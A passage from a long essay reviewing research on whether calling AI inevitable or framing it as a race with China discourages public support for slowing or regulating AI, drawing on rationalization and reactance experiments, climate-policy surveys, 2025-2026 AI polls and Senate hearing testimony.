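Earlier surveys had found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between how likely people think an event is and how much they want it. Such a correlation could come from wishful thinking, where wanting an event makes it seem likelier, instead of rationalization, where thinking it likely makes people want it. Kay and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by varying the odds they gave participants. Opinion polls about AI are ambiguous in the same way. If enthusiasts are more inclined to call AI inevitable, that doesn't show that a sense of inevitability made them enthusiastic.

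### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

According to another theory, people who lose a freedom value it more and resent whoever took it, a response called reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people rationalize a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it is not.

In one study, 76 undergraduates read that experts favored lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the students who read only about the experts, those told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favorably (a standardized effect of 0.26), and those told it depended on a vote viewed them less favorably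 (−0.18, just short of significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and there was no clear effect either way among people who seldom drove.

The students might have inferred that a law nobody could stop must be a good law. To test this, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. For half of them, the ban was in India. The Indian ban had no significant effect on how much they valued using a phone while driving, whether or not the ban was certain. They valued this phone use less when an American ban was certain, and more when officials might still vote the American ban down, even if the chance of that was "quite small."

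These results are hard to reconcile with the election study. An eight-point forecast could not have made the result seem certain in 2000, yet partisans still warmed to the candidate they opposed. Perhaps people reacted differently because a ban takes away a particular freedom and an election result usually doesn't. People may see AI in either way. An office worker might see it as a product that is coming whether she likes it or not, and an illustrator might see it as something that will take away her living.

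Laurin and colleagues also doubted that people would rationalize every outcome that is certain. Their example is a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages. Human extinction is presumably even harder to see as a good thing, so someone who takes the worst warnings about AI literally may be less prone to rationalize than someone who mainly expects AI to be a nuisance.

### Opinions before and after a change

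Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory, in the days around three changes. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes. When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, the 50 residents surveyed just afterward liked the ban better than the 29 surveyed just before. When Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, 121 smokers surveyed again after the law took effect remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported. Another 127, surveyed again just before it took effect, did not.

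The largest of the three studies followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. In the three days afterward, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the pattern held even for people who had wanted another candidate or disliked his performance at the ceremony. Laurin registered the plan for this study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result. But every American got the same president on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and something else that week could have improved opinions of him.

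Party loyalty is another possible explanation for changes like these. Wass and Vesa surveyed the same Finns before and after their government enacted two reforms and found that support grew among voters of the governing parties. Those voters may have been following their leaders rather than accepting a new situation. The size of the shift also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed opinion less.

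*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) provides the best evidence that resistance to a policy fades once it takes effect. It combines survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands (Becker, 2025). In the experiments, British and German participants read about a measure that was either about to start or already a year old, and they resented the planned measures more. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* describes two of the experiments, one with 244 Britons and one with 809 Germans. A vaccine mandate or motorway speed limit made people less angry if it was already in force than if it was still planned, whatever they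 thought of vaccines or speed limits in general. People think mostly about their personal losses before a change and more about the benefits to society afterward.

These experiments compare planned policies with existing ones, so they do not directly test the 2012 finding about certain and uncertain restrictions. That finding comes from small groups, with about 25 people per condition in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and no large direct replication seems to exist. *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared two mandatory versions of an environmental initiative with a voluntary one among about 110 people, and neither mandatory version provoked significantly more reactance. But *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that COVID-19 vaccine mandates could make people resentful enough to be less willing to get a flu shot.

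Some related findings have failed to replicate. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory test of a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people adjust their attitudes to fit their behavior. The test did not reproduce the effect. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* records a failed Japanese replication of a 2005 study by Kay and others about how people defend their society when someone criticizes it. Neither replication concerns likely election results or laws that are certain to take effect, but both involve theories that the rationalization studies draw on. It is reasonably well established that people object less to many policies once those policies are in force, but much less clear whether calling something certain in advance has the same effect.

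### Three ways to hear "inevitable"

The voter who was about to write to her senator might respond to the claim that AI is inevitable in at least three ways. She might decide that AI won't be so bad, as the partisans did about the other side's candidate. She might get angry and write a longer letter. Or she might stay just as frightened but not write, which is the response that critics of the inevitability claim usually worry about.

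People who do nothing about AI may have come to approve of it, or they may be resigned to it. Those who approve have become less afraid, while those who are resigned are still afraid but no longer believe anyone can act on that fear. A poll on whether people had contacted their senator could not distinguish the two groups, so researchers have to measure both fear and the belief that someone can act on it. The rationalization experiments don't settle how common resignation is, because they measured what people liked, valued or resented and not whether they thought they could change anything.

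The 2012 results suggest that small differences in wording could matter. If people accept AI when told it "will definitely be built" but resist it when told it "will almost certainly be built", a speaker who admits a small chance of stopping it may provoke more opposition than one who admits none. The effect would also depend on listeners believing the speaker. The 2012 participants read that a government had already made its decision, which is more convincing than a chief executive's prediction about a whole industry.

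Laurin and colleagues speculated that their findings might help explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, though many other things contributed to them. In their account, people put up with a regime that seems permanent but find it intolerable when a similar one falls in a neighboring country. If so, a visible success in restraining AI anywhere might do more to revive opposition than further warnings about the danger.

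The same findings apply to restrictions on AI. A company has good reason to fight a bill that might still fail, and its employees may value their freedom to train large models more highly during the fight. If the bill passes, some of their resentment may fade. Opposition to a proposed AI law is therefore a poor guide to how much will remain a year after the law takes effect.

### Do voters want to act alone on climate?

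The replacement and race claims are about what others will do. Climate policy is the best-studied comparison. Each country pays for its own emission cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so each is tempted to free ride by leaving the cuts to others.

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked whether citizens want their own country's effort to depend on other countries' efforts. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 percent said that their side should do as much as it could even if others did less. The figure was 76 percent in the United States and ranged from 61 percent in Turkey to 92 percent in Portugal. In a World Bank poll in 16 countries, people answered separate questions about what they wanted if other countries reached a climate agreement and if they didn't. An average of 86 percent favored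 action in both cases, and 8 percent favored it only if others reached an agreement.

In the World Bank poll, people who expected action to raise energy prices supported it at least as strongly as people who didn't, which suggests their support wasn't just an easy way to sound generous. The 2009 survey also presented both positions as things that "some people" and "others" believe, so respondents had less reason to think that one answer was correct.

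Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults, recruited online, what the United States should do if most other countries increased, maintained or cut their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries stayed at current levels, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries burned more.

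When participants imagined other countries slightly increasing their use, 7 percent wanted the United States to do less, but 9 percent wanted it to do more, often to make up for the others. Across all five scenarios, 55 percent never changed their answer, 23 percent consistently followed other countries and 5 percent consistently did the opposite. The sample leaned Democratic, but Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to keep the same answer throughout.

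People who give the same answer whatever other countries do may be committed to acting, or they may never have wanted to act, in which case news about other countries can't discourage them. About one participant in nine wanted American use to stay the same whatever others did, as did about one in four Republicans.

McGrath and Bernauer's 2017 review, *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy*, also found that support drops somewhat when surveys mention costs and free riding, but stays high. It describes people as "surprisingly nonreciprocal." Their own predispositions and the cost of a policy affect their support more than what other countries do. In an experiment by Bernauer, described in Inside Science's *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action*, Indian support for acting alone fell only from 60 to 58 percent.

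These surveys mostly ask what a country should do, and people can support a policy out of duty without expecting it to work. A German who wants her country to cut emissions whatever China does may still think the cuts will hardly affect the climate. So the studies show that people seldom abandon a climate policy because others won't join, but they provide much less evidence about whether people believe the policy will work (response efficacy).

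### What happens when China is the other country

Opponents of American climate policy have long pointed to China, much as opponents of AI regulation do now. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which said the United States should not sign a climate treaty unless developing countries also had to limit their emissions. Ordinary Americans have been less demanding in surveys that Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues have run repeatedly since 2002, using a question that names China. Tingley and Tomz averaged nine of these surveys and report that 80 percent of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. Another 9 percent wanted cuts only if both industrial countries and developing ones such as China, India and Brazil made them too, 4 percent only if other industrial countries did, and 7 percent wanted none.

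That question mentions China in a list but doesn't claim that China is refusing to act. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) provides a closer test, using survey experiments in China and the United States. Support for further action at home rose when people learned that other countries were cutting emissions, but did not always fall when they learned that others were emitting more. Whether people wanted to respond in kind depended on what their own country had done before and on which country was emitting more. A rival's misbehavior can therefore weaken support in some circumstances, so the averages don't show that naming China never matters.

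Chinese respondents don't appear to be waiting for the United States either. *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy* (Bernauer, Dong and colleagues, 2016) found strong support in China for climate policy that doesn't depend on other countries. In the World Bank poll, 96 percent of Chinese respondents wanted their country to act with or without an agreement. But Chinese citizens may hesitate to contradict official policy in a survey, and their opinions have less influence on their government.

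Governments often make conditional offers, promising to do more if others will. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested such pledges with three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased support in other countries for ambitious policy. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges are better suited to winning support at home. An American promise to pause AI if China does might then reassure American voters but fail to impress the Chinese public. It could still influence the Chinese officials who would negotiate.

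### Whether free riding explains climate politics

Governments, as well as voters, may be willing to act when others don't. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that fear of free riders explains little of what governments do. Using quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials, they found that governments adopt climate policies whether or not others do, and whether or not a treaty exists to stop free riding. They think the main conflict is within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

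On this view, a senator from a coal state who says that China must go first may really be protecting coal, and would find another objection if China did go first. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same behavior, which makes them hard to tell apart. Their evidence also doesn't rule out free riding by governments that ignore what other countries do. In standard models of free riding, a country does a little for its own benefit, and that amount may not depend on what others do.

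Their argument suggests a way to test whether people who cite China against AI regulation are sincere. If they are mainly worried about the race, they should object less to a rule that barely affects the American lead, such as a requirement to report accidents, than to a unilateral pause, and they should support a treaty that binds both countries. If they oppose all three equally, the cost of regulation probably explains their opposition better than the race does.

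Companies may care more than the public does about whether other countries act. Steffen Kallbekken, a Norwegian climate policy researcher quoted by Inside Science, pointed out that companies often resist rules that their foreign competitors don't face, and that a policy's chances depend on industry as well as voters. Companies could therefore block a law by persuading legislators that other countries won't act, even if the argument persuades few voters.

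### Whataboutism and surrender

In *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), William Lamb and colleagues collected 12 arguments that accept climate change as real but justify doing little about it. They sorted these into four groups: arguments that shift responsibility to someone else, recommend surrender, promote inadequate solutions, or emphasize the downsides of action.

*Whataboutism* is the argument that our emissions are trivial next to another country's, so it makes no sense for us to act until that country does. This resembles the replacement claim about AI. The typology's free rider excuse is the related argument that others will take advantage of our restraint and leave us weaker, which is similar to the race claim.

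The surrender group contains two kinds of fatalism. One is the belief that effective measures are impossible because they conflict with human nature or with how people live in a democracy. The other, doomism, is the belief that it is already too late to prevent a catastrophe. The inevitability claim is similar to the first, though people who make it usually blame competition and profit instead. People can believe that nobody will stop AI without being doomists, since they may expect it to turn out well.

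The typology describes the arguments people make without measuring whether they persuade anyone or showing that they are wrong. Lamb and colleagues recognize that people may offer these arguments in good faith and that the arguments often build on legitimate concerns. For example, a small country's emissions are a tiny share of the total, but that isn't a complete reason for inaction, because many small shares add up to a large one, like the beans in Glover's story of the bandits.

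### Underestimating how many others agree

People may also hold back because they underestimate how many others agree with them. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 Americans to estimate national support for several major climate policies. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 percent, but the average estimates were between 37 and 43 percent. Between 80 and 90 percent of Americans guessed too low.

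When people are unsure of a percentage, they tend to guess near the middle, which would make any large majority look smaller but can't explain why the average estimate fell below 50 percent. Some of the gap may still reflect weak support, because a survey counts people who only somewhat favor a policy, while participants may have been thinking of people who care about it.

Mildenberger and Tingley studied these second-order beliefs in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019), using six surveys of the public and of political and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All the groups underestimated how many people held pro-climate views, and people's guesses about others leaned toward their own opinions. The elites' mistake matters because a legislator who underestimates support for a policy may drop it even if no one lobbies against it.

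Underestimating public support for a policy can discourage someone from acting even if her other beliefs are correct. A voter may correctly believe that a carbon tax would reduce emissions and that Congress would pass one if enough people demanded it. But if she thinks only 40 percent of Americans want one when the true figure is 66 percent, she may not bother to demand it. If many supporters reason as she does, legislators hear from few of them, and the low estimate starts to look correct.

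### How far the climate findings apply to AI

Acting alone may achieve less in AI than in cutting emissions. If ten countries emit equally and one stops, world emissions fall by 10 percent even if the other nine cut nothing. But if one of the ten AI developers in the earlier example withdraws, the chance that someone builds the dangerous system falls only from 97 to 96 percent. Someone can therefore consistently want her country to cut emissions alone but not to pause AI alone.

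A country that refuses to cut emissions also gains little power over others. It may get cheaper energy and some factories, but it can't use them to disable another country's army. If a country could gain that kind of power by continuing to develop AI, voters' support for limits might depend on other countries' participation much more than it does on climate. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in this respect. In the early 1980s, polls found that large majorities of Americans favored a nuclear freeze by both superpowers, but support dropped sharply when pollsters said the Soviet Union would end up stronger.

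Trade may be another closer comparison, because one country's tariffs directly hurt another's exporters. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), a study of the US-China trade war, argues that foreign protectionism can affect support for free trade, as can domestic factors such as education and gender. People who are generous about climate action may still insist on fair exchange when they think a rival is profiting at their expense.

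Other climate findings are more likely to apply to AI. Tingley and Tomz found that many people who would not relax their own country's climate efforts to punish a polluting country would support economic sanctions against it or shame it in international forums, especially if it was breaking a treaty. Voters could take the same view of a country that cheated on an AI agreement, and the United States already has chip controls it could tighten in response. Public support for punishing cheating without abandoning the agreement would make the agreement more stable.

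The tendency to underestimate public support for a policy probably carries over best from climate to AI, because it does not depend on how a country's restraint affects its power. People have little direct evidence about what strangers think of any national policy, and they have had less time to learn what others think of AI policy because it is newer than climate policy. But someone whose friends all worry about AI may instead overestimate how many Americans want to slow it down, and would then be unprepared to find that her senator has heard from almost nobody.

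## What polls, experiments and hearings show about AI

Polls about AI usually measure how worried people are and what they want the government to do, but rarely what they think a policy would achieve. For example, "Do you support a pause?" measures what people want. "If the United States and China both paused, would AI be safer?" measures response efficacy, and "Could the two countries keep such an agreement?" measures collective efficacy.

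Support for a pause and belief that it would help can change independently. Suppose 60 percent of voters support a pause, and 50 percent both support it and expect it to help. If a claim about China cuts the second figure to 20 percent and leaves the first alone, a poll on support will show no change, even though half of the supporters will have lost their main reason to call a senator.

Even careful surveys can leave out whether people think efforts to slow AI would work. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down, and for several bans, including a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. Those questions separate mild measures from drastic ones, but a person could strongly support all of them and still expect every one to fail.

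### An early experiment on arms race messages

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI. According to *Support for AI Development* (2024), 41 percent of respondents supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it. In one part of the survey, which *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, they tested what people thought after reading different arguments about a race with China.

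All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China both spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. One group of about 500 people read nothing more. Another group read a short news article in which a senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead. A third read an article, quoting Elon Musk, that warned the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The last group read the same warning plus a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

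Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Zhang and Dafoe found that people, on average, weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. The articles people read made little difference to their answers, except for the one with Musk's warning. People who read it agreed less that the United States should invest more in military AI, and they preferred cooperation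 to investment, while the other groups agreed with the two statements about equally.

Zhang and Dafoe describe the exception as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, but the tables published with the experiment don't show what it is a percentage of. They measured agreement on a scale, so the figure may mean a drop of 0.27 points. It does not mean that 27 percent of readers changed their minds.

The exception could also be a fluke. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. (This treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not quite.) Hawking's article contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect. But the lack of other effects doesn't prove that the articles did nothing. About one person in eight gave no opinion, which left about 430 in each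 group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

The official's article, which comes closest to the race claim, did not noticeably reduce people's wish to cooperate with China. That is mild evidence that the race claim doesn't destroy support for joint measures. But the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only the added effect of an official's argument, not the effect of the race story itself. The questions also covered only military spending and cooperation, not a pause, a safety law, or whether cooperation would work.

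### Less control, more support for a ban

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports later experiments that measured people's sense of control, though they did not test the effect of any of the three claims. Researchers told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by political campaigns and compared them with people who had not received this information. Those who learned about the deception felt less personal control and became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use.

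Support for a ban rose even though people felt less in control of their lives, so feeling powerless does not always make people give up. Support may have risen because the same information made AI seem more dangerous. But feeling in control of one's own life is different from believing that a ban would succeed. The information also gave people someone to blame. A message that nobody can stop AI does not, so it might still reduce support for a ban.

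Among people who had not read about the deception, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported an AI ban. By 2026, the polls below indicate, Democrats had become more eager than Republicans to slow AI down. The polls asked very different questions, but the change suggests that each party's views on restraining AI aren't fixed and may depend on who is president.

### How answers change when a pollster names China

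When pollsters don't mention China, most Americans want AI developers to slow down or submit to rules. In September 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), from the same month, found that 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

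In AP-NORC interviews that began eleven days after President Trump rejected a slowdown, citing China, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. Trump's argument had evidently not convinced most Republicans that the pace was right, but there is no early September result for the same question to show whether it had persuaded some of them.

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June in which 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Republicans and people who lean Republican were more likely to say this (54 percent) than Democrats and people who lean Democratic (34 percent). The difference by age was larger, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving that answer, compared with 26 percent of those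 under 30.

An earlier survey by the research organization RAND roughly agrees with Pew's, although it seems to show much more enthusiasm. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND called this a "resounding yes" to the idea that the United States must win, but a 6 is barely above the middle of the scale, and only 37 percent chose 10. Pew's total is similar, at 77 percent, if it includes the 34 percent who said leadership was somewhat important.

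RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that fear of a Chinese lead comes from general attitudes to China rather than fears about AI. If so, teaching people about AI's dangers might do little to change how persuasive they find the race claim.

Neither survey made people choose between safety and leading in AI, and a person can want both. Ortutay and Sanders report that when AP-NORC asked about several goals separately, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. These ratings are indirect evidence of which goal people would choose, but a few pollsters have asked them directly.

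Poll answers depend on how plainly the question states the drawbacks of caution. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage its risks, and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose caution. But the question as reported gave no explicit drawback to being careful, and many people would like to be careful and still win.

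The Change Research poll of April 2026 asked about stricter rules that could mean losing the lead in AI, and a majority still preferred them. Swartz adds that Republicans opposed regulation more than other voters did, but more of them favored it than opposed it. In March 2025, Change Research had found that majorities in both parties supported stricter rules even if the rules could make American companies less competitive globally.

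People were more divided in a September poll for the news site Politico. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

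Support is lower in the polls that state the tradeoff more clearly, going from 80 percent to a majority to a split, and the clearer wording probably explains some of the difference. But the Politico poll asked about slowing down, which is more drastic than careful development or stricter rules. It also appeared a few days after Trump had turned the slowdown into a partisan question. Only an experiment that varied the mention of China and kept everything else the same could isolate its effect.

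Of these polls, Politico's comes closest to the case of the frightened voter who doesn't send her letter, since many respondents feared extinction and still would not accept a slowdown. They may have thought a slowdown useless, or its drawbacks too great. The question's wording suggests the second explanation, because it described a slowdown as a way to reduce the risk and asked whether it was acceptable. Respondents who doubted that a slowdown would reduce the risk had no way to say so.

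Questions about giving up the lead are also hard to interpret because many respondents may not think the United States has it. In Pew's survey, 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were equal and 33 percent weren't sure. A voter who thinks China is ahead may see little to lose from stricter rules, so choosing them doesn't show that she would sacrifice a real lead for safety. Among Democrats, who care less about leading, 43 percent thought China was ahead, compared with 30 percent of Republicans.

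The belief that China is ahead could also lead to either reaction. One person may conclude that the United States must hurry, and another that the race is lost and American policy hardly matters. Pew didn't ask respondents which conclusion they drew.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another September poll, found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. They may oppose stopping it because they think that is impossible, which would fit the inevitability claim, but they could equally want the medicines and discoveries that AI might bring.

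### The few questions about whether action would work

The best recent evidence on whether people believe AI risk can be reduced comes from a different CBS poll, conducted with the polling firm YouGov in May 2026. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Those doubters were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs.

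So fear of AI and doubt about the government go together, at least when the fear is about jobs. The theory of fear appeals predicts avoidance from people with that combination. But the question mixes several beliefs. A doubter might think that Congress will never pass a law, that a law would fail, or that officials don't care. Someone who expects students to keep cheating with chatbots could give the same answer with no opinion on whether governments can prevent a catastrophe.

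Change Research's March 2025 survey also covered efficacy, but of policies for staying ahead of China. Most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development, and they had mixed opinions on whether current policies were achieving this. The race claim implies that policy can protect an American lead. Voters who doubt that are skeptical of the race policy itself, but may be no more hopeful about a pause.

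Zhang and Dafoe asked the most useful question, because it was about collective efficacy. Each participant in their 2018 survey estimated the likelihood that the United States and China could cooperate on each of three AI problems, drawn at random from a list of five. The average estimate ranged from 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48 percent for making AI systems act in line with human values.

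Those odds are far from hopeless, though the average could hide wide disagreement. Everyone might have guessed about 48 percent, or half the participants might have said 90 percent and the other half 6. Some may have guessed near the middle because they were unsure. They answered before the chip controls, the alarm over DeepSeek and the calls for a slowdown, so their estimates may be out of date. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 5 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on US-China relations, but hostile governments can still reach an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

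The main surveys sort as follows. A "priority" here is how much someone cares about the American lead.

| Survey | When and whom | What it asked about | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | A wish, loosely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | Threat to human survival; independent safety standards | Fear; a wish |
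| Politico (Goddard) | September 2026 | Possible destruction of humanity; slowing down at the risk of falling behind | Fear; a wish weighed against the lead |
| Change Research (Swartz) | April 3–7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead | A wish weighed against the lead |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | Importance of American leadership | A priority |
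| RAND | Spring 2025; 2,000 adults | Importance of American leadership | A priority |
| CBS News and YouGov | May 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | Whether government policy will ensure appropriate use | Efficacy, mixed with trust |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018; 2,000 adults | Whether the United States and China can cooperate | Collective efficacy |

Only two of the eight sources measure efficacy, and neither includes a question about whether a pause would reduce the danger. Neither compares people who had heard one of the three claims with people who had not. There is therefore very little evidence on whether the claims lower efficacy among the public.

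Online polls that ask a website's readers whether it is too late to stop AI can't show how common that belief is in the country, or even among the site's readers, because readers choose whether to take part. If 20 percent of a site's readers think it is too late, and they are three times as likely as the others to answer, they will make up 43 percent of the responses.

### Distrust of government and companies

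The two-thirds of Americans who doubt that policy will ensure appropriate use of AI may have reached that view without thinking about China. Many distrust the people who would have to act. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent said that neither party could do a good job of handling AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do it better and 21 percent the Republicans. In the same survey, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought neither his administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

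Only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor. Large majorities said in a CBS poll in May that AI companies encourage people to use AI partly to gain more power and to replace human workers.

Distrust of Washington and belief in the race claim predict different doubts. A person who accepts the race claim should doubt a law that binds only American companies but think better of a treaty that also binds China. Most of the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups responded this way. A person who distrusts Washington should doubt both, since the same officials would enforce the law and negotiate the treaty. That person should trust either one more if someone independent checked compliance.

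In the CBS poll of May 2026, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Distrust fits this pattern better than the race claim does. Republicans care more than Democrats about the lead over China, so they should have been the more doubtful party if the race claim were the main source of doubt. The obvious explanation is that Republicans had more confidence in a Republican administration. The evidence is limited, though, because the two parties differ in many other ways and "appropriate use" has little to do with China.

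But distrust doesn't seem to reduce the wish for rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how far people in seven countries, including China, agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, as did those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government or technology companies had no significant effect. Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll likewise wanted their government to write new rules, even though they thought it was failing to take the risks seriously.

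Dissatisfaction with current rules may even increase demand for better ones. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on the adequacy of existing European Union rules were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements for AI. The study concludes that people judge whether current efforts go far enough instead of just following a party. Since the data are correlational, a general liking for rules could explain both answers. Still, some of the Americans who told CBS that policy would fail may have been criticizing current policy and would expect more from a different one.

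People are similarly ambivalent about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in May, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet 54 percent wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility, slightly more than the 51 percent who wanted the federal government to have it. Many people apparently want to give responsibility to institutions they don't trust, perhaps because they can't think of any others.

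Distrust could also protect people from the three claims. The claim that China will win if America slows down comes most often from AI companies and officials. A listener who believes the companies want power may suspect them of making excuses and keep supporting a law. Another may believe the claim because she expects companies and governments to be too selfish to hold back. Since distrust can make people more or less likely to believe the claim, researchers would need to measure distrust before people hear it.

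A fairly cheap experiment could test separately whether the race claim and distrust make people doubt that AI risk can be reduced. Researchers could show half of the participants a short statement that China will build advanced AI whatever America does, and show the others nothing about China. Everyone would then estimate how much each of three measures would reduce the danger: an American law, the same law with independent inspectors, and a treaty with China that both sides could verify. If the race claim causes doubt, the statement should lower the estimates for both versions of the law more than the estimate for the treaty. If distrust causes doubt, adding inspectors should raise confidence in the law whether or not people read about China. About 400 people in each half would be enough to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation four times out of five. That sample is smaller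 than any in the table, but comparing the effects on different measures would take more people.

### Six Senate hearings

A senator's belief that a pause is impossible matters more than a voter's, because senators can vote on whether one happens. Few senators answer surveys, but they explain their views in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony.

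Leach divided the testimony into passages, usually about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. Witnesses from the technology industry often said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building AI that serves the country's values and interests. Leach calls this last idea AI nationalism. Senators frequently expressed these ideas too.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, also said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle." Dally was right about published algorithms and software, but the chips that his company sells have to be physically shipped.

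At the second hearing, in July 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He explained this by comparing AI to a gold rush, with no rules, hardly any law enforcers and everybody trying to get to the gold. Two of the three witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

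Blumenthal argued that the people pursuing AI will not stop, because the rewards are enormous and no rules restrain them. He doubted collective efficacy, meaning people's ability to bring about a pause together. He didn't say that a pause would fail to make AI safer or that it would cost too much. His forecast was correct, since no general pause followed. But it rested partly on the lack of rules, and as one of the hundred US senators, he was among the people best placed to create them.

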